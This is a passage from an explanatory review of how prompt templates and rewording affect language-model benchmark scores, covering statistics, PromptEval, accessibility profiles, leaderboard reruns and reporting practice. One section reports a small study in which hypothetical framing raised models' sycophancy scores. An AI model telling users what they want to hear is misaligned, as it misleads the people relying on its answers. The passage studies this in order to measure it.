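where V_a, V_b and V_c are the variances of the three parts and V_r is the variance between repeated runs. The formula treats the questions and templates as random samples from all those the evaluator might have used. Adding questions shrinks every term except V_b/T, which only more templates can reduce.

Suppose V_a is 0.15, V_c and V_r together are 0.06, and the templates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, so V_b is 0.0004. With one run of each combination, the standard errors are:

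| Questions | Templates | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 1.6 points |

Using four templates gives a more precise score than using ten times as many questions, and takes fewer than half the runs. Evaluators who ignore the template term can also become overconfident as they collect more data. Messing simulated this with LLM judges that compared pairs of chatbot replies. The target was the average result over three judges and five judging prompts. With 2,000 comparisons per model, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one combination.

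On MMLU, however, templates contributed little to the uncertainty. Messing ran three models on 200 questions with four templates, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% between templates. Terms involving the template accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off for length. Messing excluded this template because it did not ask for the same form of answer. Including it and marking the incomplete replies wrong would have raised the template share from 2.7% to 70%.

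Messing's 2.7% is compatible with the finding by Romanou and colleagues that switching prompts accounts for about half the variance in most open models. Their figure is a share of the variance of individual marks and includes interaction, which mostly averages out over a benchmark. Their prompt changes also included heavy typos. Messing's share would rise with more questions, because the question term would shrink while the template effect stayed the same.

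*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that prompt variation had a statistically significant effect on MMLU and BoolQ (p < 0.00001 for both) but explained only about a thousandth of the variance of individual marks. With accuracy near 75%, even this small share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between prompts, which could be enough to reorder two closely matched models. The paper found no significant effect on GPQA or IMDB film reviews.

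### How much spread chance produces

Ten equally good templates will still get different scores on a finite set of questions. Suppose each has a true accuracy of 70% and every answer is independent of every other. On 100 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. Among ten draws from a normal distribution, the highest exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the expected spread is about 14 points. The same calculation gives these expected spreads for other cases:

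| Templates | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 23.0 | 7.3 |

Chance has the largest effect at 50% accuracy, where it would produce an expected spread of 4.9 points across ten templates on 1,000 questions. FormatSpread's median spread across ten formats is larger, at 7.5 points.

The independence assumption makes these figures too high for most real tests. Evaluators use the same questions with every template, and a question that is hard under one template is usually hard under the others. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula that shows how much this matters. With *n* questions, *k* runs of each, an average success probability of μ, and a variance of σ² in that probability between questions,

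variance of a score = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

The second term comes from the difficulty of the chosen questions. If the templates are equally good on every question, this term raises or lowers all their scores together and does not affect the spread. If μ is 0.7 and σ² is 0.14, two-thirds of the variance comes from question difficulty. With one run per question, the expected spread for ten templates then falls from 14 points to 8 on 100 questions, and from 4.5 to 2.6 on 1,000.

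Many evaluators have the model always choose the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly identical marks. Chance then affects scores mainly through the choice of questions. If the opening example had included only questions 1 and 2, template 1 would have scored 100%, template 2 50% and template 3 zero. This 100-point spread would have come entirely from the interaction between template and question, which cancels out over all four questions.

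Paired tests make use of the fact that the questions are the same. McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare two models, also works for two templates. If *x* questions are right only under the first template and *y* only under the second, the test statistic is approximately

z = (x − y)/√(x + y),

and a value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose two templates score 72% and 70% on 1,000 questions. If their marks differ on 60 questions, split 40 to 20, z is 2.6 and the difference is significant. If they differ on 300, split 160 to 140, z is only 1.2. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so published accuracies alone are not enough to run the test.

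Testing only the best and worst of many templates exaggerates the evidence that templates differ. Ten templates form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would be significant at the 5% level even if all the templates were equally good. An evaluator can instead shuffle each question's scores at random among the templates, recompute the gap between the best and worst templates, and repeat this thousands of times to estimate how large a gap would arise if the choice of template had no effect.

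Bootstrap resampling is useful for putting an interval around a difference between scores. The evaluator draws a new set of questions from the original set, with replacement, keeping all the marks for each question together. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. This interval accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of templates. Bootstrapping is also less suitable for the spread between the highest and lowest scores, because the noise added by resampling tends to widen it.

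The same calculation applies to developers who report only the score from their best template. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A developer who tried ten equally good templates on 100 questions could therefore expect to report about 77% for a model with a true accuracy of 70%.

### PromptEval

Running a hundred templates on every question is expensive, but running each on only a few questions makes the scores very noisy. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, deal with this by pooling information across templates and questions. Their method, PromptEval, uses item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Templates take the place of students. If θⱼ is the strength of template *j* and dᵢ the difficulty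 of question *i*, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − dᵢ))).

A template of strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. For a template of strength 1.5, the chances are 82% and 38%.

PromptEval estimates the whole distribution of scores in four steps:

1. It picks a small set of template-question pairs, balanced so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.
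2. It runs the model on those pairs and fits the strengths and difficulties by logistic regression, which takes seconds on a laptop.
3. For each template, it adds the observed marks to the predicted probabilities for the remaining questions and divides by the total number of questions.
4. It sorts the estimated scores, which gives the median and other percentiles.

Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what a user with no experience writing prompts might get. Both percentiles depend on which templates are in the pool.

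With few runs per template, it is hard to estimate each template's strength separately. The better versions of PromptEval therefore predict a template's strength from its features, such as the number of colons or a vector that represents its text. Results from one template then inform the estimates for templates with similar features.

Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on data in which models had answered every question under every template. The MMLU data covered 15 open models and 100 templates, and the rest came from the LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard experiments of Mizrahi and colleagues. PromptEval was given only 200 to 1,600 results per task, and 200 was about 1% of the total. All versions estimated the distribution better than averaging each template's observed scores. With only 200 results, averaging is a weak baseline, because each of 100 templates is tested on two questions and can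 score only 0, 50 or 100%. PromptEval estimated medians accurately from 200 results but needed more for extreme percentiles. On MMLU, it estimated percentiles across 100 templates accurately using about as many results as two ordinary evaluations. Its advantage shrank when the researchers kept only a fifth of the templates.

The formula has no interaction term, so a stronger template has a better chance on every question. Fitting it to the opening example would give all three templates the same strength and treat the changes in individual marks as random. PromptEval can therefore estimate the templates' accuracies well without showing which questions a given template gets wrong. The proof that its estimates converge to the true distribution assumes that the formula is correct. The tests against complete data do not depend on that assumption, so they are better evidence that the method works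 in practice.

Polo and colleagues also applied PromptEval to an LLM judge. GPT-4o-mini scored four chatbots of similar ability under 100 versions of its judging prompt. Some versions led to higher scores for all four, but the chatbots' order also changed under 36% of the versions.

### How templates affected MMLU scores

For the complete MMLU data, Polo and colleagues used templates that differed in separators, spacing and similar features of layout. Each model's average score over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, however, most models had an average spread of around 10 points.

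A 10-point spread across templates within one subject is weaker evidence of a template effect than its size suggests. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or roughly 250 per subject. If 100 templates were equally good, with 70% accuracy and independent answers, the expected spread within a subject would be 14.5 points. If two-thirds of the variance comes from question difficulty, which is the same for every template, the expected spread falls to 8.4 points. Chance in which questions were chosen, including how templates interact with particular questions, could therefore account for most of the observed spread. On all 14,000 questions, the expected spread is at most about 2 points, which is consistent with the small variation in the overall scores.

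Polo and colleagues then used Kendall's W to check whether the same templates did well across subjects. W ranged from 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL to 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it, with Mistral-7B next highest at 0.35. Unrelated rankings from 57 subjects would average about 0.02, so there was some agreement across subjects for every model, but usually not much. The top templates for Gemma-7B-it and Mistral-7B contained many commas, and one had a comma after nearly every word. Template rankings for the same subject were also only weakly similar across models, with W no higher than about 0.25, so an evaluator could not have found one layout that suited all 15 models. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Messing's later MMLU test also found little variation between ordinary templates.

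### Accessibility profiles

Even the full distribution of a model's accuracy across templates doesn't show how its correct answers are spread over the questions. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures this with each question's accessibility, the share of its equivalent phrasings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the set of these shares over a whole benchmark. The researchers reworded the questions and kept the surrounding instructions fixed, so their results are more about phrasing in general than about templates, but the same measures work for both.

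If pᵢ is the accessibility of question *i*, and a user tries *k* randomly chosen phrasings, then

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ,

Reliable@k = average of pᵢᵏ.

Access@k is the chance that at least one of k phrasings gets a correct answer, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. The model in the opening example gets every question right under at least one template and no question right under all three. Suppose a second model always answers questions 1 and 2 correctly and always fails on 3 and 4. Both models average 50%, but the first is better for a user who can check answers and try again, and the second is better for a program that needs correct answers to the same questions every time.

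Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the phrasings, then used two other models and an entailment test to check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98% of the pairs they examined. Each question had at least five phrasings, with a median of 7 to 10 depending on the benchmark. The table shows the share of questions that a model answered correctly under some phrasings and incorrectly under others, as a median across 18 to 21 models.

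| Benchmark | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 23.6% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.7% |
| SimpleQA | 6.0% |

SimpleQA's figure is low because of a floor effect, since the median model answered only 2.9% of its questions correctly. Hua and colleagues found 73% agreement, so by the same measure 27% of their questions had mixed results.

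Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of cases. This disagreement partly follows from how the measures are defined. For two phrasings, Access@2 + Reliable@2 always equals twice the average accessibility, so if two models have exactly the same average, a lead on one measure means an equal deficit on the other. Only 11 of the 118 pairs had one model ahead by more than 2 points on one measure and behind by more than 2 points on the other, but some of these gaps were large. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama-3-8B was 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

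Faghih and colleagues also separated the effect of rewording from random variation, which was not possible in *Brittlebench* because it ran each prompt only once. Four models answered seven phrasings of each question, five times per phrasing, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between phrasings than between repeated answers to the same phrasing. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%, so random variation accounts for a little over a third of the differences between phrasings and rewording for the rest. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% correctly.

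The profiles also provide evidence that reasoning made Qwen3's answers more dependable across phrasings on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, but less dependable on MMLU. Turning on thinking mode lowered average MMLU accuracy across six model sizes by only 3.0 points. But 32% of the questions became less accessible, 25% became more accessible, and the share answered correctly under every phrasing fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, that share rose at all six sizes. A program extracted the chosen answers for marking on MMLU, so the marking may have contributed to the fall there.

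A basic profile need not require more prompts than an ordinary evaluation. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, testing two phrasings of half the questions estimated average accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points in at least 95% of simulated samples for every model. Reliable@3 was much harder to estimate on MMLU and BFCL, using three phrasings of a third of the questions.

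### The Taylor-expansion account

These models describe how marks vary without explaining why a model reacts to wording at all. Liu and Chu attempt an explanation. Their limit on how far the correct answer's log-probability can change between two prompts comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function near a point by a straight line:

log P(*y* | *h*₁) − log P(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀),

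where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the two prompts' vectors at some layer and *g* is the gradient at *h*₀. The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the limit is the length of *g* times the distance between the prompts' vectors. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 5 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.5, a factor of 1.6 in probability.

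The straight-line approximation is reliable only when the two vectors are close together. Liu and Chu assume they are, because the prompts mean the same thing, but in Llama-3.2-3B the vectors end up about 70 apart. At that distance, the function could curve enough for the true change to exceed the supposed limit. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and suggest adding second-order terms. The analysis also covers only one output token, so it does not extend directly to long answers.

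Liu and Chu contrast this growing distance with what happens in image classifiers. In an object-recognition network they trained, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. In language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart, and Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to this. But they measured the two distances differently. They rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between any two to 2. The language model's vectors cannot have been rescaled in the same way, because they were as much as 70 apart. Some of the growth could therefore come from longer vectors in later layers, even if the angle between the prompts stayed the same.

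Liu and Chu tested the account on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. Making the two prompts' vectors equal reduced sensitivity more when done in later layers. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way. The drop to 0.73 means that the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of 2 instead of 12. The other models and datasets showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that differences between the internal vectors cause differences in the output. It does little to support the Taylor expansion in particular, because under almost any account, copying one prompt's internal state into another would make the outputs more alike.

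Another test compared how far different kinds of edit to a template moved the vector. Reordering many tokens moved it further than reordering a few, and typos usually moved it further than paraphrases. The paper is inconsistent about whether reordering tokens or replacing single words moved it further. The main text reports a larger distance for reordering, but the appendix reports a larger distance for replacement in every case.

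Liu and Chu also checked whether the limit predicts changes in correctness. They used PromptSensiScore, the share of template pairs under which a question's mark differs, averaged over questions. It is 2/3 in the opening example. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to have a higher PromptSensiScore. However, the Llama family had only two models and three other families had three each, so the trend lines are weak evidence that the limit predicts how often correctness changes.

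## Published benchmarks run again with other templates

People mostly use published benchmarks to decide which of several models is best. If the models' ranking changes when someone runs the same benchmark with a different template, that decision depended on the template.

### A leaderboard with five prompts

HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University, ranks models using one fixed prompt setup. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven of these benchmarks, using HELM's prompt and four alternatives. The table shows the average accuracy for each prompt over all models and benchmarks, and how much longer each alternative made the prompt.

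| Prompt | Average accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's own | 60.5 | 0 |
| Same instruction in a new layout | 61.4 | 138 |
| New layout, asking for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 164 |
| Reasoning, with worked examples chosen by a search | 66.5 | 1,741 |
| Reasoning, with examples and instruction chosen by a search | 66.2 | 1,816 |

Most of the gain came from asking for reasoning. The new layout alone added only 0.9 points on average, but some scores changed far more. Llama 3.3 70B's score on GPQA rose from 40.4% to 55.8%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GSM8K fell from 84.0% to 77.3%.

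When Aali and colleagues took each model's best result from the five prompts, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% with HELM's prompt. With the best prompts, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%. Claude's final lead is well within the margin of error, which is too small to explain the loss of a 13-point gap. The gap likely closed because o3 Mini reasons before answering whatever the prompt, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without its reasoning mode, did so only when asked. Picking the best of five results on the test questions also favours lucky scores, so the average gain of 6 points is probably a little too high.

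Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tuned a separate prompt for each of five models from 2024, whose names they withheld. GPT-4o suggested changes to the instruction, and the program kept a change only if it raised the model's score on a set of validation questions. They did this for three public datasets and five from the software company SAP, then compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau:

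τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

The average was 0.23, so about six of every ten pairs of models kept their order. When the tuning also chose worked examples, the average over the three public datasets was 0.36. Five models form only ten pairs, so the value for a single dataset is weak evidence. The value for OpenbookQA was −0.11, but the models already did very well on that dataset, and small changes can reorder models with similar scores. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so some of the reordering may be chance.

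### Embedding models

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and is trained so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. A search engine can rank documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector. Many recent embedding models accept an instruction in front of the text, such as "Classify the sentiment of this tweet:", which changes the vector. These models don't write replies, so a template can't lower their scores by leading them to give a correct answer in a format the grader rejects.

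In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six open embedding models with up to 0.6 billion parameters on 11 English datasets from MTEB, a public benchmark. The tasks were search, classification, clustering and judging how similar two texts are. MTEB gives each model one score per task, using a default prompt from either the task or the model's developer. For comparison, they had three language models write short prompts for each task and kept 38 to 45 per task after removing near-duplicates.

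For most model-task pairs, the standard deviation across prompts was small relative to the mean score. Each model's median was between 2 and 6% of the mean, but the three BGE models reached 30 to 45% on some tasks. The examples below, with scores multiplied by 100, show both kinds of error that a single default prompt can cause.

| Model and task | Default prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
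| bge-base, sentiment of tweets | 41.7 | 51.8 | 41.7 |
| bge-base, similarity of news articles | 46.6 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| bge-large, finding evidence for a claim | 87.3 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| bge-small, finding arguments on a topic | 57.6 | 57.6 | 0.9 |

The BGE models use the default prompt "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task. It describes the two search tasks well and the other two badly, which probably explains the pattern. bge-base can therefore do better on tweets than its MTEB score, and a user who writes a new search prompt for bge-small should expect a lower score than the one MTEB reports.

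Across all six models, most default scores were above the median for the generated prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare this to selective reporting in science, and note that developers can do it without meaning to mislead, by publishing the prompt that worked best. A default could also do well because the developer trained the model with it, or because the generated prompts are worse. The prompt behind bge-small's 0.9 begins "Retrieve relevant argument in eng for Touché Task 1", which few users would write. However, in most cases the BGE models had broadly similar scores with ten human-written prompts per task and with the generated ones.

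Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then tested how far the choice of prompts could change the ranking. They gave one model its best prompt on every task, and gave the other five either their default prompts or their worst ones. The table shows the favoured model's average rank over 1,000 resamples of the tasks and prompts.

| Favoured model | Defaults for all | Own best, others' defaults | Own best, others' worst |
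|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the six models can rank first, but only if one party chooses every model's prompt and picks the worst one for each rival. A developer who controls only one model's prompt has much less influence on the ranking. According to the paper's text, bge-large rises from fifth to third in that case, but its average rank in the resampling barely changed. The top three stayed nearly the same, and the gains were mostly among the BGE models.

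### Alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it lies. In July 2026, a few trainee researchers reported a five-day project on whether rewording the prompts changes the results. They ran 14 models on a test of honesty, a test of whether a model tries to persuade people of harmful things, and their own test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt. Some changed the formatting or added typos, while others changed the tone, sentiment or framing, which the researchers expected to have larger effects. LLM judges scored the replies.

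Changes of tone and sentiment did not consistently move scores more than typos did, and more capable models did not consistently have more stable scores. Presenting the situation as hypothetical had the clearest effect, which was to raise sycophancy scores. It affected less capable models more, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The evidence for this was weaker in the other two tests.

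The project was too small to rule out other effects. It used only two original prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four replies to each variation. In the first two tests, a model's score for a variation was based on eight yes-or-no verdicts, so each verdict was worth 12.5 points. Many scores were also close to the minimum or maximum, which can hide changes. With so many combinations of test and variation, one consistent effect could be due to chance.

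Whether a change in score would reveal a fault depends partly on whether the template changes the request. An extra space or a typo doesn't, so a model that becomes less honest because of one has a fault. A hypothetical frame can call for a different answer. Someone who asks about an imaginary business plan may want help developing it, while someone about to invest their savings needs to hear about its flaws, and a good adviser would answer them differently. Developers also use context to change behaviour on purpose. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai in 2026, safety instructions placed before the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

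A change in the prompt can justify a different reply without justifying a different score. If a user sounds upset, for example, the reply can reasonably be gentler but should still be true. An evaluator can decide before the test which variations should leave the score unchanged, and report those separately from the ones that change the situation.

### Reworded medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded questions from MedMCQA, a large medical multiple-choice benchmark, so the study covers phrasing in general more than templates. One set of changes replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". The other restructured sentences, for example by moving a clause or switching to the passive. Alkaeed tested two general models and three medical ones on 100 randomly chosen questions for each kind of change.

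The response rate in the table is the percentage of replies that counted as valid. BERTScore measures how similar a reply is to the reference answer.

| Model | Response rate, original | Synonyms | Restructured | BERTScore, original | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 90.5 |
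| ClinicalBERT | 99.0 | 96.3 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 86.1 |
| BioBERT | 98.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 83.7 |

All five models did worse with restructured sentences, and medical training did not prevent the drop. They also followed formatting instructions less often, with BioBERT's rate falling from 97.5% to 90.1%. Alkaeed concludes that minor changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice, giving the example of a patient whose diagnosis changes from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs.

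The numbers only weakly support that conclusion. Alkaeed describes a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but the results table has no accuracy figures, and these percentages roughly match the response rates. The formula counts valid responses, but the illustrated case treats a wrong diagnosis as a failure, so it is unclear what makes a response valid. BERTScore does not settle the question either because, as Alkaeed acknowledges, such measures can miss a negation or the stage of a disease, so a dangerous error could score well and a harmless rewording badly.

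The design adds further doubts. A fall from 99% to 94% on two separate samples of 100 questions is just under two standard errors, so for any one model it could be due to chance. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, since one of the paper's examples of a synonym replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope". ClinicalBERT and BioBERT are built to analyse text and do not normally write replies, but Alkaeed used them without further training and does not explain how they produced their answers. The earlier study of doctors' prompts by Ceballos-Arroyo and colleagues is better evidence that phrasing matters in medicine.

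### The 2023 leaderboard discrepancy

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. In the discussion thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant noted that the developers mentioned custom prompts but did not disclose them. Another ran the benchmark with HELM and got close to the published score.

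Hugging Face then compared the three implementations of MMLU whose LLaMA-65B scores appear in the opening section. Their prompts differed slightly. The original implementation began with a line naming the subject and gave the question without a label. HELM kept the subject line and added "Question:" before the question. The leaderboard's version, from EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, dropped the subject line and added "Choices:" above the options.

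Scoring full answers, as the harness did, probably affected scores more than the labels did. It brought the scores of strong and weak models closer together. The eight models ranged from 25.6% to 63.7% with HELM but only from 33.3% to 52.7% with the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B scored at chance level with HELM and almost 8 points higher with the harness. After volunteers corrected the harness, Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

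Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five worked examples per subject for every model and the same prompts for all except Claude. Stanford CRFM released the raw prompts and predictions, and compared its scores with those the models' developers had reported.

### What evaluators disclose now

Evaluation libraries now make templates easy to see and change. EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* documents four built-in templates for the harness: lettered options, a cloze form, a written reply that ends with a letter, and step-by-step reasoning. Users can switch between them by adding a word to the task's name, and can change the instruction, labels, separators and closing cue separately. "MMLU, run with the harness" therefore no longer identifies a template without the format's name and any changes to it. EleutherAI's *Your First Task* tells contributors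 to raise a task's version number after any change that breaks comparability, and describes an option that prints the finished prompts. In Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, each task also has a version number and a function that builds its prompt.

Independent evaluators mostly use one template for every model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis promised in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* to use consistent prompts without worked examples and to disclose its templates. The document includes the full text of some templates, including the long instructions for the company's tests of office work. For HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, the company uses the benchmark's official prompt, which asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. It repeats several tests three or five times. This averages out random variation between runs, but not the effect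 of the template, which is the same each time.

Artificial Analysis also warns readers when its scores are not comparable with someone else's. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, it uses the benchmark creator's tasks but supplies the documents in a different form and uses a different judge. Epoch AI publishes the code for its tests and complains that other evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature, so nobody can trace why two scores differ.

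Developers' reports often combine scores from several evaluators, so two numbers side by side in a table may come from different templates. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think explains that Gemini's scores count only the first attempt and use the default sampling settings, with several trials averaged on small benchmarks. Scores for other companies' models come from those companies unless a note says otherwise. In Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the source varies by benchmark. Google ran every model itself on one long-document test, but took the results for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from the organization that runs it. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) puts the results on one page and the methods on another, so a copied table lacks the information needed to check whether the templates differ.

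### One template, a tuned template, an average or a range

An evaluator can report a model's score on one fixed template, its score on a template tuned for that model, or the average or range of its scores across several templates. This choice can change which model looks best, as this invented example shows.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Best | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
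| Model X | 72 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 68–72 |
| Model Y | 78 | 70 | 56 | 78 | 68 | 56–78 |

Model Y scores higher with template 1 and when each model uses its best template. Model X scores higher with template 3 and on average. All of these results are valid because each comparison measures something different.

| What to report | Question it answers | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed public template | How do the models compare under these exact conditions? | One run per question | Train on the template, or choose one that suits a favoured model |
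| A template tuned for each model | How well can each model do after someone has worked on its prompt? | A search for every model and task, and often longer prompts | Search longer for one model, or tune on the test questions |
| An average over several | How well does a model do with a typical wording from this set? | One run per question and template | Choose a set that resembles the model's training templates |
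| A range | How much could the score differ for someone using another wording? | The same as the average | Leave out the templates on which the model does badly |

A fixed template takes the least compute to run and is the easiest to repeat. HELM also defended simple, generic prompts, arguing that models should not need "model-specific incantations". Publishing the template lets others check the score, but it also lets developers train on the template. An evaluator can reduce that problem by keeping a few extra templates private and checking whether the ranking stays the same with them.

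Sadjoli and colleagues recommend tuning the prompt when a company is choosing a model for one application, since it will tune the prompt before using the model anyway. Aali and colleagues paid less than $10 for their most expensive optimization run, although the worked examples it added made every later prompt about 1,800 tokens longer. Fairness is a harder problem than cost, because a developer who tries a thousand prompts for its own model and ten for a rival's will usually make its own look better. Aali and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how much searching they did. MTEB lets developers supply their own prompts, so it already mixes tuned and untuned templates, and it doesn't record the effort behind each.

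Averages and ranges suit models that will have many users who write prompts differently. Aali and colleagues recommend reporting results for several prompts, as do Kostiuk and Enevoldsen. PromptEval can estimate the distribution of scores across prompts from a fraction of the runs. A range is hard to interpret without the average score and the number of templates.

If an evaluator publishes the score for every question under every template, readers can compute any of these summaries themselves. Publishing these scores requires no extra runs and helps readers notice when the evaluator has chosen a convenient summary. It does not reveal templates that the evaluator tried and left out, so the evaluator has to fix the list of templates before seeing the results.
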